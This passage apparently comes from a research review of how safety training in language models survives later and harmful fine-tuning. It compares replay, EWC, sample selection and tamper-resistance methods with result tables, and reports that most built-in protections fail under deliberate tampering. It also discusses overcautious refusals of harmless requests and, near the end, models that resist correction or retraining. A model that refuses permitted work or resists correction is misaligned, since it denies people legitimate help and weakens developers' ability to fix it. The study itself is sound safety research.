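g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

For g = (3, −2) and s = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The model still learns through the first weight, but the step no longer moves the second weight in the direction that harms safety. This guarantees only that a very small step won't raise the safety loss on the stored examples. A larger step can still raise it because of curvature.

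EWC adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

total loss = task loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the safety loss is to weight i, so changing an important weight adds a larger penalty than changing an unimportant one by the same amount.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers, next to the score on the new task.

| Method | Unsafe after mathematics | Mathematics score | Unsafe after coding | Coding score |
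|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

The three methods that store safety examples did best. DER and Refresh Learning continue the safety training alongside the new task, so their success shows how easily a developer can repeat that training more than how well the original training lasted. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a handful of safety examples quickly restored refusals. LwF is better evidence that the original training can survive, because it doesn't reuse the safety data.

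LwF failed when the new data contained too many harmful examples. When harmful examples replaced a tenth of the mathematics data, LwF's unsafe rate was 2.7% and DER's was 2.3%. When they replaced a fifth, the rates were 55.6% and 3.5%. But DER was overcautious. With a tenth of the data replaced, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

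DER needed few stored examples. Alssum and colleagues normally kept 250 for 5,000 training examples, and cutting this to 50 raised the unsafe rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. DER also lowered unsafe rates from about 80% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and 4.0% on Gemma-2B. But each model went through only one later stage. *SafeAnchor* criticizes existing safety protections in general for the same limitation, and points out that damage can build up over several stages.

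### Leaving out the examples that do most damage

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models in four successive stages, on general instructions, then mathematics, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. Their method needs no safety data. For each batch, it discards examples with unusually high or low loss, calculates the size of the gradient for each remaining example, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size.

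Examples with large gradients tend to be those whose expected answers look least like the model's own. Many are short-answer questions, to which the model would normally write a longer reply. Training on them can therefore change a lot of behaviour unrelated to the task.

The table shows unsafe answer rates on AdvBench, averaged over the four stages and three seeds. O-LoRA keeps the weight changes for different tasks in perpendicular directions, and the KL penalty discourages changes in the model's output probabilities.

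| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium-gradient selection | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Selecting examples at random helped, so training on fewer examples probably accounts for part of the benefit. Selecting them by gradient size helped more. Capping large gradients lowered Qwen2.5's rate only to 31.2%, which suggests that the choice of examples matters as well as the size of the steps.

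The method didn't clearly harm learning. Average scores on the three later tasks were 60.9% with selection and 59.1% without it for Qwen2.5, and almost equal for Llama. Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients made all three models even safer, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. One would expect this if small gradients mostly mean that the model has little left to learn from those examples.

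Llama's average result is less certain than it looks because the unsafe rate varied greatly over the four stages, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points. On HarmBench, a wider set of harmful requests, selection lowered Llama's unsafe rate from 27.8% to 5.0%. The method also needs 51% more computing.

Bach and colleagues offer some evidence that safety fades because models move back towards their pretrained behavior. Models fine-tuned on large-gradient examples gave outputs closer to the pretrained model's than models fine-tuned on medium-gradient examples did. But this compares two fine-tuned models with each other, so it doesn't show that either moved back towards the pretrained model during fine-tuning.

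The weak results for the KL penalty are also relevant to Plaut's experiment, because DPO uses a related penalty to keep the model close to its reference model. Such a penalty evidently doesn't guarantee that safety will last. But LwF, which penalizes changes to internal states instead of outputs, worked well for Alssum and colleagues, so a penalty's strength and target probably matter a great deal.

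### Building protection into the first stage

A developer who won't control the later training has to prepare the model for it. One way is to train the model to keep working when its weights change at random. Chen and colleagues proposed this after proving that a wider basin, as measured with random noise, limits how much damage fine-tuning can do. Each training step adds random noise to the weights, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This minimises the average loss over the noise, which for small noise of size σ is about

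loss at the original weights + ½σ² × (sum of the curvatures in all directions)

The slope's effect averages to zero because random noise is as likely to move each weight up as down. This leaves a penalty on curvature, so training favours flat regions.

Chen and colleagues used this method to pretrain a version of GPT-2 with 127 million parameters, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. The model lost less of its earlier ability than models pretrained with a standard optimizer or with two other methods that favour flat regions. This supports the general idea, but the model had no safety training, so the experiment did not test whether safety training would last.

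Other methods rehearse the later training itself. At each step, they simulate an update that would weaken safety and adjust the current weights so that the model would stay safe afterwards:

total loss = ordinary loss at θ + λ × penalty at θ′

Here θ′ is the model's weights after the simulated update. The penalty can be high if the updated model stops refusing or if harmful training has made quick progress. Some methods instead aim to make harmful training ruin the model's general abilities.

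*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 protections of these and related kinds. Each prepares the model for a limited set of changes, such as noise up to a certain size or a short simulated training run, but later training can go beyond those limits.

### How long built-in protection lasts

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the protections on four models by running harmful fine-tuning for longer. All 72 protected runs ended with more harmful answers than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

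Every run got worse, but that includes rises as small as 0.022, so the comparison with unprotected models is more informative. After three passes through the data at the highest learning rate, the six protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one finished at 0.528. Almost all the benefit of the protection was gone.

The one exception was a protection called VAA, which kept the harmfulness of a model named Zephyr below 0.07 in every run. But VAA also lowered the model's starting score on general ability from 0.664 to 0.425. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting with only one seed, which makes a single success hard to interpret.

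Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a broader evaluation, *TamperBench*, which tested 21 open models, five of them with built-in protections. For every model, at least one form of tampering raised harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1 while lowering the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. They also rebuilt seven protections from published methods, and none withstood the strongest tests.

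The results depended heavily on how hard the test was. In a weaker test, tuning a protection called Booster lowered the final harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. In the full-strength test, every version of Booster tried ended at 0.82 or higher, so a developer who had run only the weaker test would have thought the problem nearly solved.

Another protection, TAR, lowered the worst result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But the protected model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the original. Part of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

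Built-in protection may be more useful against accidental damage than against deliberate tampering. After harmless fine-tuning, a version of the same Llama model with a protection called CRL had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 without it. After deliberate tampering, both versions averaged 0.85. The first result matters to developers whose customers adapt a model without trying to remove its refusals.

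Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered such material from pretraining data and reports that the resulting models appear to resist more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tested. Fine-tuning can remove a refusal without removing the knowledge behind it, but it has to teach the material to a model that never learned it. Hossain and colleagues tested only protections based on refusal, so their negative results don't extend to filtering. However, they cite a review which found that protections often withstand thousands of training steps in their inventors' own tests but only several hundred in tests by others, so claims about filtering also need outside testing.

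### A model that resists correction

A method that makes a model harder to change may preserve its mistakes along with its safety, because nothing about a gradient step marks it as harmful or as a correction. Suppose a developer's first stage made an agent too cautious, and the second stage was supposed to make it more helpful. The 84% persistence in Plaut's result would then be a drawback, because most of the caution would remain.

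Jagadeesh and colleagues hope for "selective persistence", in which a model resists harmful changes but remains open to good ones. They have some evidence for this from prompts. Across five health tests, a prompt encouraging bad medical advice lowered the beneficial-trait model's average score by 0.119 and the ordinary model's by 0.251. A prompt encouraging careful advice helped both about equally.

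But prompts don't change a model's weights, so a model can accept correction in conversation and still be hard to retrain. Rewarding openness to correction, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did, may therefore not keep a model easy to retrain. They warn that the same methods could lock in undesirable traits.

Protections applied during later training are easier to reverse than protection built into released weights. If a developer changes its policy on what to refuse, it can replace the stored examples or drop the penalty. Someone has to notice that the examples are out of date, or replay will keep teaching the old policy. Protection built into released weights can't be removed this way, and the developer may need to correct those weights too.

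To measure this drawback, researchers could teach protected and unprotected copies of a model the same harmless mistake, such as refusing to discuss gardening, then count how many examples it takes to correct each copy. They could also put the same copies through harmful fine-tuning. If protection slowed both kinds of training equally, it would have made the model harder to change in general, whereas developers need protection that slows only the harmful training.
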